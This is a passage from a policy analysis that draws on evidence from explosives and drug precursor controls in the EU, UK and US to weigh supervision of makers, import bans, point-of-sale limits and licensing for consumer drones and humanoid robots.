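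The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) made a mainly qualitative judgement of the EU's first regulation on explosives precursors. The regulation, which applied from September 2014 until a 2019 law replaced it, barred the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations, unless a member state chose to license or register purchases instead. Attacks with explosives became more common and more deadly in the years after the EU adopted it, but the make-up of terrorist groups also changed, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. The evaluators also had few statistics and little time to observe the regulation's effects, and much of the information about attacks was classified.

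Twelve national authorities, 70% of those that reported on the question, noticed a tangible fall in the amount of restricted chemicals available to the public. Some manufacturers stopped making the products, and some shops stopped selling them even in countries without a ban. One member state reported that annual police cases involving explosives precursors had fallen by a third.

This evidence is fairly weak. Most of it is the opinion of the authorities that enforce the rules. Only 24 of the 273 companies surveyed replied, and few of those were retailers. The evaluators found almost no restricted products at the large online shops they checked, but wrote that such products remained easy to buy online. Both could be true if smaller sellers ignored the rules. The value of sold production rose for every restricted substance except one, which suggests that ordinary shoppers were buying less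 while industry, which the ban didn't cover, carried on as before.

Attackers could still get the chemicals after the regulation took effect. In a number of the cases police investigated, terrorists had obtained regulated precursors legally, or at least without stealing them. The attacks in Paris, Brussels and Manchester all came later, and each involved an explosive that requires a restricted chemical. A bomb-maker needs far less than a drug producer who supplies a whole region, so a fall in availability that would hurt a drug business may barely inconvenience a terrorist. The evaluators couldn't count the people who gave up because the chemicals were too hard to buy.

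The evaluation also shows why explosives precursors are harder than drug precursors to regulate high up the supply chain. Many are ingredients of ordinary household products, and the European Commission describes their supply chain as much more complex. Retailers often thought manufacturers had to identify and label the restricted products, while manufacturers thought the duty didn't apply to them because they don't sell to the public. As a result, some shops didn't know they were selling a restricted product. A regulator who wants to act early in the chain has to specify who in it is responsible for each duty.

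### Few makers of humanoids, many sources of drones

Two Chinese companies, Unitree and AGIBOT, shipped most of the world's humanoid robots in 2025. Each shipped more than 5,000 of the roughly 15,000 that reached customers, according to Omdia figures reported by ABC News. A regulator that supervised only these two companies would have covered over two-thirds of the market. The best-known American makers, Tesla and Figure AI, each shipped a few hundred at most.

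The market may not stay this concentrated, since UBTECH alone claims 11,000 orders for its new home model. But a regulator would still deal with dozens of companies at most, compared with the tens of thousands of pharmacies and hardware shops that sell precursors.

Wholesale rules for chemicals mostly require distributors to notice when a customer wants much more than its business could need. A similar rule for robots would help against someone who tried to buy a fleet under a false pretext, but not against a smuggler with one machine. The most successful chemical interventions cut off companies that were supplying criminals in bulk, and there is no sign that any robot maker is doing so.

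Supervising makers would do more about harms that are not the buyer's fault, such as takeover, spying and faulty design, because usually only the maker can fix a flaw in a robot's software or stop it sending data to a distant server. Two firms ship most humanoids, so inspecting a few models would cover most of those in use. For these harms, the case for supervising makers is therefore stronger for humanoids than for chemicals.

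Closing a company, however, would be a much cruder measure for robots than it was for chemicals. When the authorities shut a supplier that diverts chemicals to illegal laboratories, the laboratories soon use up what it sold them. If they shut a robot maker, its machines stay in people's homes for years, with nobody left to fix their software. A regulator might do better to keep a careless maker in business under close supervision.

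Drones are a harder case. A few large companies, above all DJI, dominate sales of ready-made camera drones, so supervising them would cover much of that market. But hobbyists can also build drones from parts, which come from many suppliers. The components that the US government considers critical include flight controllers, navigation systems, radio links, motors and batteries, according to a notice from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates communications equipment. Motors and batteries go into many other products, so a regulator who tried to watch everyone who sells them would face the same difficulty as the EU did with household chemicals.

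A rule for manufacturers affects drones that people already own only if the manufacturer can still change the drones' software, and it doesn't affect home-built drones.

### The American import bans

The United States has acted at the top of the chain by stopping new foreign-made models at the border. Most electronic devices need the FCC's approval before anyone may import or sell them there. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and products on the list can't get this approval. In December 2025 it added all foreign-made drones and their critical components. On 28 July 2026 it added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices", which it defines as mobile robots such as humanoids and four-legged robots, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026).

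The definition may include much more than humanoids. The law firm Fenwick lists autonomous mobile robots among the devices in question, and according to the news article *US Is Banning Foreign Robots* (2026), the definition is broad enough to cover robot vacuum cleaners. If so, the ban applies to the most common consumer robot as well as to a few thousand humanoids.

Both bans apply only to new models. Owners can keep their machines, and shops can go on importing and selling any model that the FCC has already approved. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) adds that a new version of an approved device needs a new approval, so the choice of foreign models will shrink and age. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the FCC has proposed going further by stopping imports of "military-grade" foreign drones that it had approved earlier.

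The current drone rule exempts toy drones. Until January 2028, it also exempts models on a list approved for the military and models that count as American-made under federal purchasing rules (FCC, 2026). Makers of drones and robots can also apply for conditional approval. The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) decides the applications for robots. Intel has already received a waiver for foreign-made factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

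The official reasons have little to do with what buyers might do. For robots, the government cited dependence on foreign suppliers and the danger that foreign powers could control the machines remotely or use them to spy on Americans. The drone ban is less clear-cut, because when it was announced the FCC (2025) mentioned criminals and terrorists as well as hostile states, and pointed to the World Cup and other large events.

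However, the ban restricts drones based on where they were made, which doesn't indicate who will fly them. An American-made drone can carry drugs over a prison wall as well as a Chinese one can. The FBI detected 1,600 drones near World Cup venues about six months after the ban took effect, but shops could still sell every model approved earlier, so that count doesn't show whether the ban works.

The bans make more sense as protection against foreign spying and sabotage. Most humanoids are Chinese, and American officials can't inspect factories in China the way the Mexican authorities could raid a company in their own country. Import is therefore the only point in the chain where they can act directly against a foreign maker. Even so, the ban will do little to change what Chinese companies make or what they sell elsewhere. An analyst at the research firm Morningstar, quoted in an Associated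 Press story on ABC News, said that the companies would lose an important future market but that their progress wouldn't slow seriously, since they have a large base at home and other countries to sell to.

The FCC could use its approval step more selectively by admitting foreign models that met certain conditions, such as passing a security test or limiting the data they send home. One decision would then cover every unit of a model, which chemical regulators cannot do for bags of fertiliser. The conditional approvals come close to this, but under present law the FCC can change the Covered List only when national security agencies tell it to. Using the same step to require safeguards against misuse by buyers would probably take a new law.

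## Limits and identity checks at the point of sale

Rules for shops have a weaker record than rules for wholesalers, but shops can refuse a sale face to face, and American legislators have focused much of their effort on them since the early 2000s. By 2004 police were reporting a record of over 24,000 methamphetamine laboratory incidents a year, according to *State Approaches Taken to Control Access to Key Methamphetamine Ingredient* (2013), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Many states responded by restricting sales of pseudoephedrine, and Congress followed with the national law of 2006. Because the states acted at different times and in different ways, researchers could compare them.

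### What happens at the pharmacy counter

Federal rules require a shop to train the staff who hand over the medicine or take the money, and to certify to the DEA that it has done so, before it starts selling, according to the DEA's *Implementation of the Methamphetamine Production Prevention Act of 2008* (2011). This applies to pharmacies, grocers, general stores, kiosks and flea-market stalls. The shop must also keep the medicine where customers can't reach it before the sale, which is how the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines "behind-the-counter" placement. The DEA says a locked cabinet on the shop floor is also acceptable.

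Buyers of pseudoephedrine must show photo ID and sign a logbook, and purchases are limited to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. The DEA's *Preventing the Retail Diversion of Pseudoephedrine* (2008), a leaflet for shops, adds that the logbook must contain a federal warning notice. The seller must give the package directly to the customer. Stallholders may sell each customer no more than 7.5 grams in 30 days, and customers may import no more than 7.5 of their 9 grams by post or carrier.

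Locked storage stops people from stealing medicine or clearing whole shelves of it, but only the quantity limit stops a customer who is willing to show ID and pay. A shop can easily apply the daily limit to its own sales, but a paper logbook doesn't show what the customer bought at other shops. The monthly limit therefore depends heavily on the customer's honesty unless shops link their records.

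Giommoni and colleagues point out that nearly all the studies treat each law as a single package, so nobody can say which of these steps matters most.

### Oregon and Mississippi

Oregon tightened its rules for shops in 2001, 2004 and 2005, and began requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine in 2006. Mississippi restricted shop sales in 2005 and required a prescription from 2010. James Cunningham's team used interrupted time series analysis to check whether laboratory seizures changed at these dates. The results, as given in the review by Giommoni and colleagues, were mixed.

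| Rule | Year | Change in laboratory seizures |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, first two shop rules | 2001 and 2004 | No measurable change |
| Oregon, third shop rule | 2005 | Down 47% |
| Mississippi, shop rule | 2005 | Down 63.4% |
| Federal limits and counter rules, measured in both states | 2006 | No measurable change |
| Oregon, prescription rule | 2006 | No measurable change |
| Mississippi, prescription rule | 2010 | Down 50.2% in one study, 77% in another |

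Comparisons with other states support these figures. When seizures fell in Oregon in 2005, they didn't change in Washington, California or Nevada, so a region-wide cause is unlikely. Idaho can't be used as a comparison because it introduced its own rule at the same time. Seizures didn't change in Mississippi's neighbours either, though Florida has a complication similar to Idaho's.

Oregon's prescription rule probably did little because, as Cunningham's team explains, the state had few laboratories left to seize by 2006. GAO, however, reports that laboratory incidents declined in both states after their prescription laws, and that police officials in both gave the laws much of the credit. Officials who have campaigned for a law or enforced it may overrate it, but both accounts could be right. Nationally, incidents fell until 2007 and then rose again, which GAO attributes to a new small-scale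 production method and to groups of people who pooled their legal purchases. If Oregon's rule mainly protected the state from that later rise, a study looking for a drop in 2006 would miss the benefit.

Prescription rules elsewhere had less success. Mexico introduced one in 2007, and studies found no effect there or in the United States. The Australian state of Queensland made certain doses prescription-only in April 2006. Treatment admissions didn't change, but the result is hard to interpret because another rule had started three months earlier. Of these four prescription rules, only Mississippi's had a clear effect in the time-series studies, and it had the advantage of starting while the state still had many laboratories.

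American politicians were also reluctant to follow. GAO counted at least 69 bills in 18 states from 2010 onwards that would have required a prescription. By January 2013 only Oregon, Mississippi and some cities and counties in Missouri had such a rule, which would make patients see a doctor to get a cold medicine.

McBride and colleagues (2011) studied seizures of small laboratories in 32 states. Giommoni and colleagues report that the state laws cut these seizures by 48% and the federal purchase limits cut them by 33%. The study's combined fall was 65%, because the two reductions together leave 0.52 × 0.67, or about 35%, of the earlier level. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), using data from 35 states, estimated that the state laws cut seizures by 36%.

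McBride's result is compatible with the finding that the federal law changed nothing in Oregon or Mississippi, because both states had restricted their shops before the federal limits arrived and the new limits added little. The federal law probably did more in states whose own rules were weak or absent. The effect of a national rule therefore depends on what local governments have already done, and a regulator who tests a useful rule in a strict state could wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

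### Fewer laboratories, but much the same supply

Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg also found no change in methamphetamine arrests, consumption or price. Mississippi's prescription rule didn't change the price either. In Oklahoma, which restricted sales in 2004, the share of positive drug tests in emergency departments even rose by 14 to 19%.

The size of the laboratories explains most of this, because only the small ones depend on pharmacies. GAO describes "small toxic labs," which make less than two ounces of the drug at a time, and "super labs" in Mexico and California, which can make over ten pounds in 24 hours, equal to more than 80 small batches.

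The DEA estimated that Mexican trafficking organisations made about 80% of the methamphetamine that Americans used. If small laboratories made all the rest, and their output fell by 36% along with seizures, the total supply would fall by about 7%, which would be hard to detect in street prices. However, the estimate dates from after the shop rules, and small laboratories may have had a larger share before them.

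A later study by Freylejer and Orr (2023) compared 39 states that adopted their rules at different times. This design is stronger because a national event would have affected states with and without a rule alike. They found that the rules more than doubled the cost of making the drug in the United States, but that imports from Mexico offset most of the effect. Giommoni and colleagues list Freylejer and Orr's estimates of the price increase as 30 to 35% near the Mexican border and 40 to 55% far from it, although they describe the increases as minimal. Dobkin's team found no increase. Shop rules probably raised the price much less than they raised the cost of home production.

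Seizure counts are also an imperfect measure. Police record an incident when they find a laboratory, a dumpsite, or chemicals and glassware, so the total depends partly on how hard they look. However, changes in police effort could produce these results only if they coincided with the rules taking effect in many states.

Removing small laboratories is worthwhile even if the drug supply barely changes. GAO notes that the solvents they use can cause fires and explosions, and that the laboratories contaminate homes with chemicals that are dangerous and expensive to remove. Children live in some of those homes. Judging the shop rules only by the price of methamphetamine would miss this benefit.

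The rules may also have increased crime. In a study of 39 states, d'Este (2021) found that thefts rose by 3.7%, burglaries by 3.2% and aggravated assaults by 2.7% after the state laws. Some people who had made their own methamphetamine may have begun stealing to buy it, but the figures alone can't prove that. Because these crimes are common, even small percentage increases can mean many more victims, so the result deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of cold medicine.

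Controls at the pharmacy counter therefore stopped the people who depended on pharmacies. To apply this to robots and drones, a regulator has to ask who depends on ordinary shops to buy them. The hobbyists who flew drones into World Cup airspace probably did. A prison smuggler with a paying customer has more reason than a hobbyist to look elsewhere if buying from shops becomes difficult.

### Sales without a counter

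The American shop rules depend on a seller who can see the customer, and online sellers can't. The National Academies committee recommended that authorities concentrate on retail sales, "especially e-commerce". All ten chemicals in its top-priority group were available online. Internet sales cross state and national borders, and buyers can stay anonymous. The committee also thought it was difficult to link one person's purchases across several online and physical shops.

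Even manufacturers often don't know how their chemicals reach online shops. No ammonium nitrate producer sold to the makers of exploding-target kits, which people use for shooting practice, yet kits containing it were on sale. The committee could not work out how the chemical got into them. A regulator who can't trace the supply of an online product will also struggle to find everyone who should be checking customers.

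The committee suggested moving the ID check to the online checkout, where the seller would ask for an electronic signature and a government ID number that it could verify. This would replace the photo ID and the logbook, but not a face-to-face conversation. It would also do nothing about foreign sellers who ignore the rule.

The EU has had similar trouble. Its evaluators judged that restricted chemicals were still easy to buy online, but they reported before the 2019 law required marketplaces to look out for suspicious transactions, so their work can't show whether that requirement has helped.

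Robots and drones are at least as exposed to this weakness. A rule that applied only in shops would miss customers who order online. A maker that sells directly to the public is easier to regulate than a marketplace with thousands of independent sellers, because the same company designs the machine, takes the order and holds the delivery address.

### Beijing's ban on drone sales

Beijing has gone further than almost anyone else in restricting drone sales. It restricted flights first, when the city government declared all of Beijing restricted airspace in August 2025. Nobody may fly a drone there without approval from the air traffic authority (Beijing Municipal Government, *Entire Beijing Region Designated as 'No Drone Zone'*, 2025). The city's legislature approved broader rules in March 2026 (Wang, *Beijing approves new drone regulations*, 2026).

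Those rules took effect on 1 May 2026 and banned the sale and rental of drones throughout the city. Beijing was the first Chinese city to introduce a blanket ban, according to Caixin's *Beijing to Impose Sweeping Drone Sales Ban From May 1* (2026). Existing owners could keep their drones if they registered them under their real names. City News Service's *Beijing to Ban Drone Sales, Tighten Airspace Control* adds that only owners whose details the authorities had verified could bring a drone into the city.

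That arrangement lasted six and a half months. In September the city announced that it would ban possession too, from 15 November. Owners could sell their drones at official buyback points, scrap them for a small subsidy or send them out of Beijing, according to ABC News' *Beijing bans drone possession in the city after earlier moves to tighten rules* (2026). The announcement followed a late-June accident in which a small aircraft hit a skyscraper, killing its pilot and injuring 13 others. A drone ban would not have prevented the crash, because the aircraft had a pilot on board.

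CCTV News' *多人违规携无人机进京被查处，北京警方发布重要提示* (2026) lists the four things the revised rules prohibit:

- flying a drone anywhere in Beijing;
- possessing or storing a drone or its core components there;
- bringing either into the city, even on the way to somewhere else;
- selling or renting either to any person or organisation in the city.

The last of these depends on where the customer is, so a shop in another province breaks the rule if it sells to a customer in Beijing. Online platforms must take steps to prevent such sales or face fines of 20,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $2,900 to $14,500), according to Radar Digital's *Beijing bans drone possession and restricts online sales* (2026). An individual who breaks the rules on possession, transport or sale risks a fine of 500 to 5,000 yuan and the loss of the drone. The heavier fines for platforms make sense, because a platform can block thousands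 of sales with one change to its delivery settings.

Beijing's rules still allow some uses, including farming, scientific research, education and emergency work, if the authorities approve them after a security assessment, so for these users the system is more like licensing than a ban.

The first reported cases came from checkpoints on roads into the city. CCTV News describes five people police caught in the first eleven days, two of them with several hidden drones. All five knew about the rules, and police confiscated their drones and fined them. The broadcaster mentions no plan to hurt anyone. Five cases are too few to judge the effect on crime, but they show that enforcing a local sales ban soon involves searching cars.

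The effect of the sales ban will be hard to measure because two national standards for drones, covering real-name registration and identification during flight, took effect on the same day, 1 May 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China Releases Mandatory Drone Standards* (2025). A before-and-after study of Beijing alone could not separate the effect of the ban from that of the standards. Researchers could compare Beijing with another large Chinese city, where the national standards apply but shops can still sell drones. They would have to use data from May to mid-November, before the possession ban also affects the results.

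Drones last for years, so a sales ban leaves many in private hands. The city decided within months to target those as well. Few democratic governments would be willing to do the same to hundreds of thousands of hobbyists.

### Quantity limits and swarms

One drone is enough for most misuse, so a limit on how many drones each customer can buy could help only against someone who wants a swarm, a group of drones that fly together under one operator or program. Few private customers need twenty drones at once, so a limit on bulk orders would inconvenience few people.

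Beijing briefly had a rule of this kind. Under the May rules, any place that held more than three drones or more than ten core components counted as a storage site, according to City News Service. The city banned new storage sites and allowed existing ones only outside the Sixth Ring Road, a motorway well away from the centre, and only if they met strict safety standards. The November ban on possession has since made this threshold irrelevant for most people.

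The threshold limited what people held rather than what they bought, which suits durable goods. Someone who bought one drone a month would never break a monthly purchase limit, but would have twelve after a year. But a shop can apply a purchase limit at the till, whereas police have to find a stockpile of drones before they can count it.

Counting components is even harder. If Beijing treats motors as core components, as the American FCC does in its list for drones, the twelve motors in three four-rotor drones would exceed the limit of ten. A hobbyist who kept that many as spares would then be classed as running a "storage site". But a limit that ignored components would miss people who build their own drones.

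The best version for drones would probably be to require sellers to ask about large orders. A light-show company or a farm could easily answer and show proof of its business. Canadian wholesalers had a similar duty to get end-use declarations from customers without a licence. Telling businesses from private customers should be easier than it is for chemicals, because large drone orders are probably much rarer than sales of fertiliser or cleaning products. The rule would cost little, but it would prevent few attacks, because attacks with many shop-bought drones are rare and a determined group could spread out its orders.

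The case for a purchase limit is even weaker for humanoids. Twenty of Unitree's R1 robots would cost about $87,000 at the June 2026 price, and a maker would notice a private customer who ordered that many. The price already has much of the effect of a limit, though that effect will shrink as robots get cheaper.

### Identity, age, refusal and resale

An identity check at the till mainly helps the police after a crime, and only if they can connect the machine they recover to a sale. The check would add little information for expensive robots, since a company that delivers a $20,000 home robot or rents it out by the month already has the customer's name, address and payment record. It would add more for a $199 drone bought with cash.

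China's national standards cover real-name registration and activation, so drone owners have to identify themselves when they set up the drone. If the drone would not fly until they did, the rule would apply equally to drones from a market stall, a website or a friend, and shop staff would not need to check anything. Pharmacies have no equivalent check, because tablets work for anyone who opens the packet.

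A shop can apply an age limit more easily than it can judge a buyer's intentions. But the limit would mostly affect careless children, and only those who buy their own drones. Parents could still give a drone as a present, and a home robot serves the whole family whoever paid for it. The smugglers and plotters who worry governments are mostly adults, so supporters of an age limit should treat it as a safety measure, like the age limits on fireworks, and not expect it to reduce crime.

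The National Academies committee also considered a right to refuse suspicious customers, which is useful only if something looks suspicious. A large purchase of an unusual chemical may stand out, but a smuggler buying one camera drone looks like any other customer. Staff without real clues may judge customers by accent or appearance, so refusal without training could do more harm than good. The right to refuse is best suited to large orders and to customers who say they want to fly a drone over a prison.

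The counter could be more useful for informing honest buyers. American pharmacies have to train their staff and put a warning notice in the logbook, and the law could likewise require drone sellers to show each customer where flying is illegal. Some of the hobbyists at the World Cup presumably didn't know the rules, and a short warning at purchase might have kept them away. A warning would cost much less than an identity check, and online shops could show it too.

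Resale is the weakest point in all of these checks. A drug maker has little use for second-hand cold medicine, but a used drone flies as well as a new one. Its first owner may sell it to a stranger for cash, and the shop's record then leads to the wrong person. Requiring private sellers to check ID and keep a logbook would be very hard to enforce, especially for cheap machines. Governments could instead place the duty on whoever owns or flies the machine, so that each new owner has to meet it.

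## Licences for buyers and operators

A licence deals with resale better than a check at the till because it applies to the person rather than to a single sale. It also relieves shop staff of the hardest judgement, since an official who can see police records decides who may have the product and the shop only has to check a document.

Governments grant licences for explosives precursors based on the applicant's character and need for the chemical, while their drone licensing rules mostly test whether pilots know how to fly safely.

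### How the European licence works

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) bans members of the public from buying, importing, possessing or using a restricted precursor above its concentration limit. Countries may license exceptions, but only up to a second, higher limit. Because the ban covers possession and use, somebody who gets the chemical from a friend also needs a licence.

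The applicant goes to the authority in the country where they plan to buy, keep or use the chemical. Officials have to consider all the circumstances, and in particular:

- whether the applicant can show a need for the chemical and a legitimate use;
- whether a weaker product or a different substance would do the same job;
- the applicant's background, including criminal convictions anywhere in the EU;
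- how the applicant plans to store it.

Officials must refuse a licence if they have reasonable grounds to doubt that the applicant's purpose is legitimate. Other member states have ten working days to answer a request about an applicant's convictions.

At each sale, the seller checks the buyer's identity and licence and writes the amount on the licence. The next seller can then see what the customer has already bought elsewhere, which a paper logbook in an American pharmacy doesn't show.

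A licence lasts at most three years, and a country can issue one for a single purchase. While a licence is valid, the authority can ask the holder to show that the original conditions still apply, and can suspend or revoke the licence if it reasonably believes they don't.

Most member states don't offer licences. The European Commission lists eight with a licensing regime: Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia and Sweden. Portugal's regime covers one substance, Slovakia's three and Sweden's four. The count of eight is approximate, because the list gives only the titles of the laws for Austria, Germany and Spain, and marks several other entries, including Ireland's and Slovakia's, as lacking further information.

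### The British licence

Great Britain introduced a licence in 2014 and kept it after leaving the EU. According to the Home Office's *EU Regulation on the Marketing and Use of Explosives Precursors* (2018), the government preferred licensing to a ban or a register because legitimate users could still buy the chemicals, shops had little extra to do, and officials could check each applicant.

The Home Office's *Licensing for home users of poisons and explosive precursors* describes the process as it stood in May 2023. Applicants paid £39.50, and the Home Office checked their criminal records and health. It automatically refused applications for purposes that had a safer alternative, including unblocking pipes and most other cleaning. Possessing a regulated substance without a licence, or supplying one to an unlicensed member of the public, carried up to two years in prison.

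Later government guidance, *Frequently asked questions*, lists further practical requirements. Adult applicants needed their documents certified by someone who had known them for at least two years and was neither a relative nor a housemate. They also had to be registered with a doctor and let the Home Office contact that doctor. Officials could use information from the police and other partners, and in rare cases gave no reason for a refusal. The government updated this guidance in March 2025 and has since replaced it.

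The Home Office aimed to decide within 28 days of receiving a complete application, but that target doesn't show how long applicants actually waited.

Few people apply for a licence. The Home Office received 388 applications between September 2014 and March 2018, or about 110 a year in a country of more than 60 million people. Each took about half an hour of work by the Home Office and half an hour by the police. The total doesn't show how many applications the Home Office refused. Nobody had appealed, but an appeal then meant going to court for a judicial review, which few people would do over a hobby chemical.

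In the same document, the Home Office claimed that licensing had been effective at keeping high-risk substances from terrorists, but gave no figures to support this. A year earlier, terrorists had used home-made explosives at Manchester Arena and Parsons Green. The government's review after those attacks found a number of gaps in the law, according to the Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Control of Explosives Precursors and Poisons Regulations 2023* (2023). The presence or absence of attacks doesn't prove whether licensing works, but these two make the 2018 claim hard to accept without evidence.

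The review also led the government to propose a maximum concentration that no licence could exceed, like the one in EU law. Most of the 118 people and organisations that answered the online consultation were members of the public, professional users or licence holders. Many objected that the limit would hurt licence holders without making anyone safer, and the Home Office dropped it. British licence holders can therefore, in principle, buy stronger products than any EU country may license.

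### Buyers who claimed to be professionals

The European Commission's 2018 evaluation of the earlier EU regulation found that some countries granted a licence unless they had a reason to refuse it, while others refused unless the applicant gave them a reason to grant it. A hobbyist with a clean record and a vague explanation could therefore expect to get a licence in one country and be refused in another.

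It also found that some buyers falsely claimed to be professionals. The restrictions covered only private buyers, so a false claim let a customer avoid licensing, and only people who described themselves honestly went through the careful vetting.

The two routes were uneven in Britain. The Home Office allowed an hour to vet a private applicant but assumed a shop would need two minutes to check that a customer was a business. Its experts thought businesses made up about half the customers for sulphuric acid, which it was about to add to the licensing list. A system with such uneven checks will mostly catch people who don't think to lie about being a business.

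The British figures may also explain why some shops stopped selling restricted products in countries where licence holders could still buy them. About 18,500 retailers sold sulphuric acid, and the Home Office expected the new rule to lead to only about 1,500 licences, or one for every twelve shops. Even allowing for business customers, few shops would stock a product and train staff to check licences for a customer who might never come, so a licensing regime can become a ban in practice even if nobody intended one.

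The 2019 regulation tried to prevent the false claims. Before selling a restricted precursor to a business, a seller must now ask for proof of identity, the customer's trade, the company's name and address, any tax or registration number, and the intended use. The seller must judge whether that use fits the trade. If it doesn't, the seller may refuse the sale and must report the attempt. The seller keeps the details for 18 months, and doesn't have to ask again within a year unless the customer's order differs significantly from earlier ones. Britain introduced similar checks in October 2023.

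The regulation also removed one of the three systems that countries could choose under the old law, in which anyone could buy as long as the shop registered the sale. Officials now either vet private buyers or exclude them.

These checks still rely heavily on the seller's judgment. The European Union's definition of a professional user includes part-time farmers, whatever the size of their land, so it can be hard to tell a farm business from a hobby. A seller who has never met the customer has to decide from documents and a one-sentence statement of intended use.

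Northern Ireland closes the gap by requiring businesses as well as the public to have a licence to obtain certain substances. Its law has done this since the 1970s because of the security situation there, according to the Northern Ireland Office's *Amendments to the Control of Explosives Precursors etc. Regulations (Northern Ireland) 2014* (2025). These "Tier 1" substances, which are of most concern, include stronger forms of ammonium nitrate. Only the public needs a licence for "Tier 2" substances. The police may inspect an applicant's storage, and the fee is £100 for Tier 1 and £35 for Tier 2, according to *Control of explosives precursors in Northern Ireland*, the official guidance that has applied since June 2026.

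A buyer gains nothing by pretending to be a farmer under Tier 1, because farmers need the licence too. But every farmer who wants the stronger product has to apply, which a government without Northern Ireland's history would find hard to justify.

It is not yet known whether the 2019 checks have reduced false claims. The European Commission held a public consultation from March to June 2025 as part of an evaluation, but had published no results by November. Britain plans to publish the first review of its 2023 changes before October 2028.

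### What vetting can find out

Officials are good at checking an applicant's identity and past convictions. In Northern Ireland, they may also consider links to people who have used explosives unlawfully. Identity and conviction checks don't show whether an applicant is planning a first offence or has committed crimes without being caught.

Stated need is harder to verify, but officials can refuse a licence without judging the applicant's intent if they can show that a safer product would do the job. The British rule on drain cleaner works this way. Honest applicants are refused along with dangerous ones, but they lose very little because they can use the safer product.

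Checks made when a licence is issued cannot detect a later change of intention. The Home Office has required holders to report new convictions at once, along with any change in mental health or substance misuse that might affect their safety, but this rule relies on the people of most concern to report themselves. Expiry helps more because, after three years at most, the holder has to go through the checks again or get rid of the chemical, since possessing it without a licence is a crime.

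Licence expiry would be a weaker control on machines than on chemicals, because an owner whose drone licence lapses still has a working drone. To stop its use, the police would have to find it or the maker would have to disable it remotely.

The British rules also require each person who has the substance to hold a licence. Every member of a club that uses a regulated chemical needs one, and so do both people when one buys for the other. Applied to a home robot, this rule would mean licensing a couple, their lodger and perhaps a grandmother who gives it instructions. To avoid this, a licence for a household machine would have to name one responsible person.

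### Tests for drone pilots

Aviation regulators already license drone users, in a loose sense. Shops generally don't have to see proof that a buyer is licensed before selling a drone, because the duty falls on the person who flies it. The table below lists the main rules.

| Rules | Who must pass a test | The test | Criminal or security check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, ordinary low-risk flights | Anyone flying a drone of 250 grams or more | Online, 40 questions; a further exam to fly heavier models (up to 4 kg) near people | None |
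| UK, ordinary low-risk flights, since January 2026 | Anyone flying a drone of 100 grams or more | Online, 40 questions, of which 30 must be right | None |
| US, recreational | Every recreational flyer, whatever the drone's weight | Free and online; the flyer corrects wrong answers until all are right | None |
| US, work and other non-recreational flights | Pilots of drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) | 60 questions at a test centre, with 70% to pass | Security vetting by the Transportation Security Administration |

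EU rules depend on both the drone and how it is flown. Makers label drones by class, and the lightest two classes, under 250 and under 900 grams, are limited to 19 metres per second. A pilot who has passed an additional exam may fly a drone of up to 4 kilograms as close as 30 metres to bystanders, or 5 metres in a low-speed mode. Operators generally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment to fly outside these limits.

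Only the American certificate for non-recreational pilots involves anything like the vetting for a precursor licence. The others are aimed at carelessness and would not stop a smuggler, who can answer questions about flying near airports as well as anyone.

There is little evidence on whether safety tests reduce careless flying. Every recreational flyer in the United States has had to take the safety test since 2021, yet hundreds of drones, few of them flown maliciously, entered World Cup airspace in 2026. The seizure totals don't show how many of the operators had taken the test, so it is unclear how many ignored what they had been taught.

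I expect a test to help most when people learn something new from it, such as a temporary ban on flying around a stadium. A single test taken years earlier can't cover such a ban. The American test for hobbyists never expires, while pilots who fly for work must take refresher training every two years.

Buyers of precursors can avoid the licence by claiming to be professionals. The American drone rules create the opposite incentive. Professionals face a harder exam and security vetting, so pilots have a reason to pass off paid work as a hobby. The EU and the UK avoid both problems by basing their requirements on the drone and the flight, whether or not the work is paid.

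### A licence for every buyer, or only for some machines

Licensing everyone who buys a consumer robot would mean vetting millions of people who only want a robot vacuum cleaner. British officials spend an hour on each precursor application. Spending the same time on each of the roughly 800,000 drones on the American register would take about 500 people a full year. Most of the applicants would be hobbyists, and someone planning to smuggle goods into a prison would pass if they had no criminal record.

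Precursor law suggests a better pattern. Weak products are on open sale, stronger ones need a licence, and the strongest aren't available to the public. A regulator could sort machines the same way, by what they can do, but the difficulty is choosing how to measure that.

Payload, the weight a drone can carry, is probably the best candidate. Few private buyers need a drone that lifts ten kilograms, so the number of applications might be closer to the British precursor figures than to the drone register. Asking whether something safer would do also works well for drones. Somebody who wants to film weddings can use a light camera drone, so officials could refuse a heavy-lift model without suggesting that the applicant is suspect. However, the limit would do nothing about spying, and light drones would still get small packages of drugs and phones over prison walls, so it would reduce the size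 of the loads more than the number of flights.

If heavy-lift drones needed a licence but businesses were exempt, the false claims would return, since farms are among the main legitimate users. Northern Ireland's approach looks right here, and would mean requiring the same licence of everyone who wants the most capable machines. The burden would be lighter than it is with fertiliser, because a farm buys a drone every few years at most.

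*Speed* matters mainly for collisions, and the EU's classes already use it. It tells a regulator little about intent.

Autonomy is much harder to license. A drone that can follow a route without a pilot is more useful to both farmers and attackers, and a software update can add this ability after the sale. A licence for autonomy would therefore have to apply when the owner turns the function on, and the maker would need to check for a licence before unlocking it.

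Humanoid robots don't yet have an obvious threshold for requiring a licence. Strength and weight affect how badly a robot could hurt someone by accident, but testing and certifying the model addresses that risk more directly than interviewing the buyer. Few humanoids are in private homes and there is little sign so far of owners misusing them, so requiring a licence to buy one would be hard to justify in 2026. A licence to unlock riskier functions might be easier to justify later.

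### When nobody is steering

Drone law separates responsibility for a drone from control of it. In Britain the *operator*, normally the owner, is responsible for the drone and registers it, while the *flyer* controls it and has to pass the test. They can be different people, for example when a parent registers a drone that a child flies.

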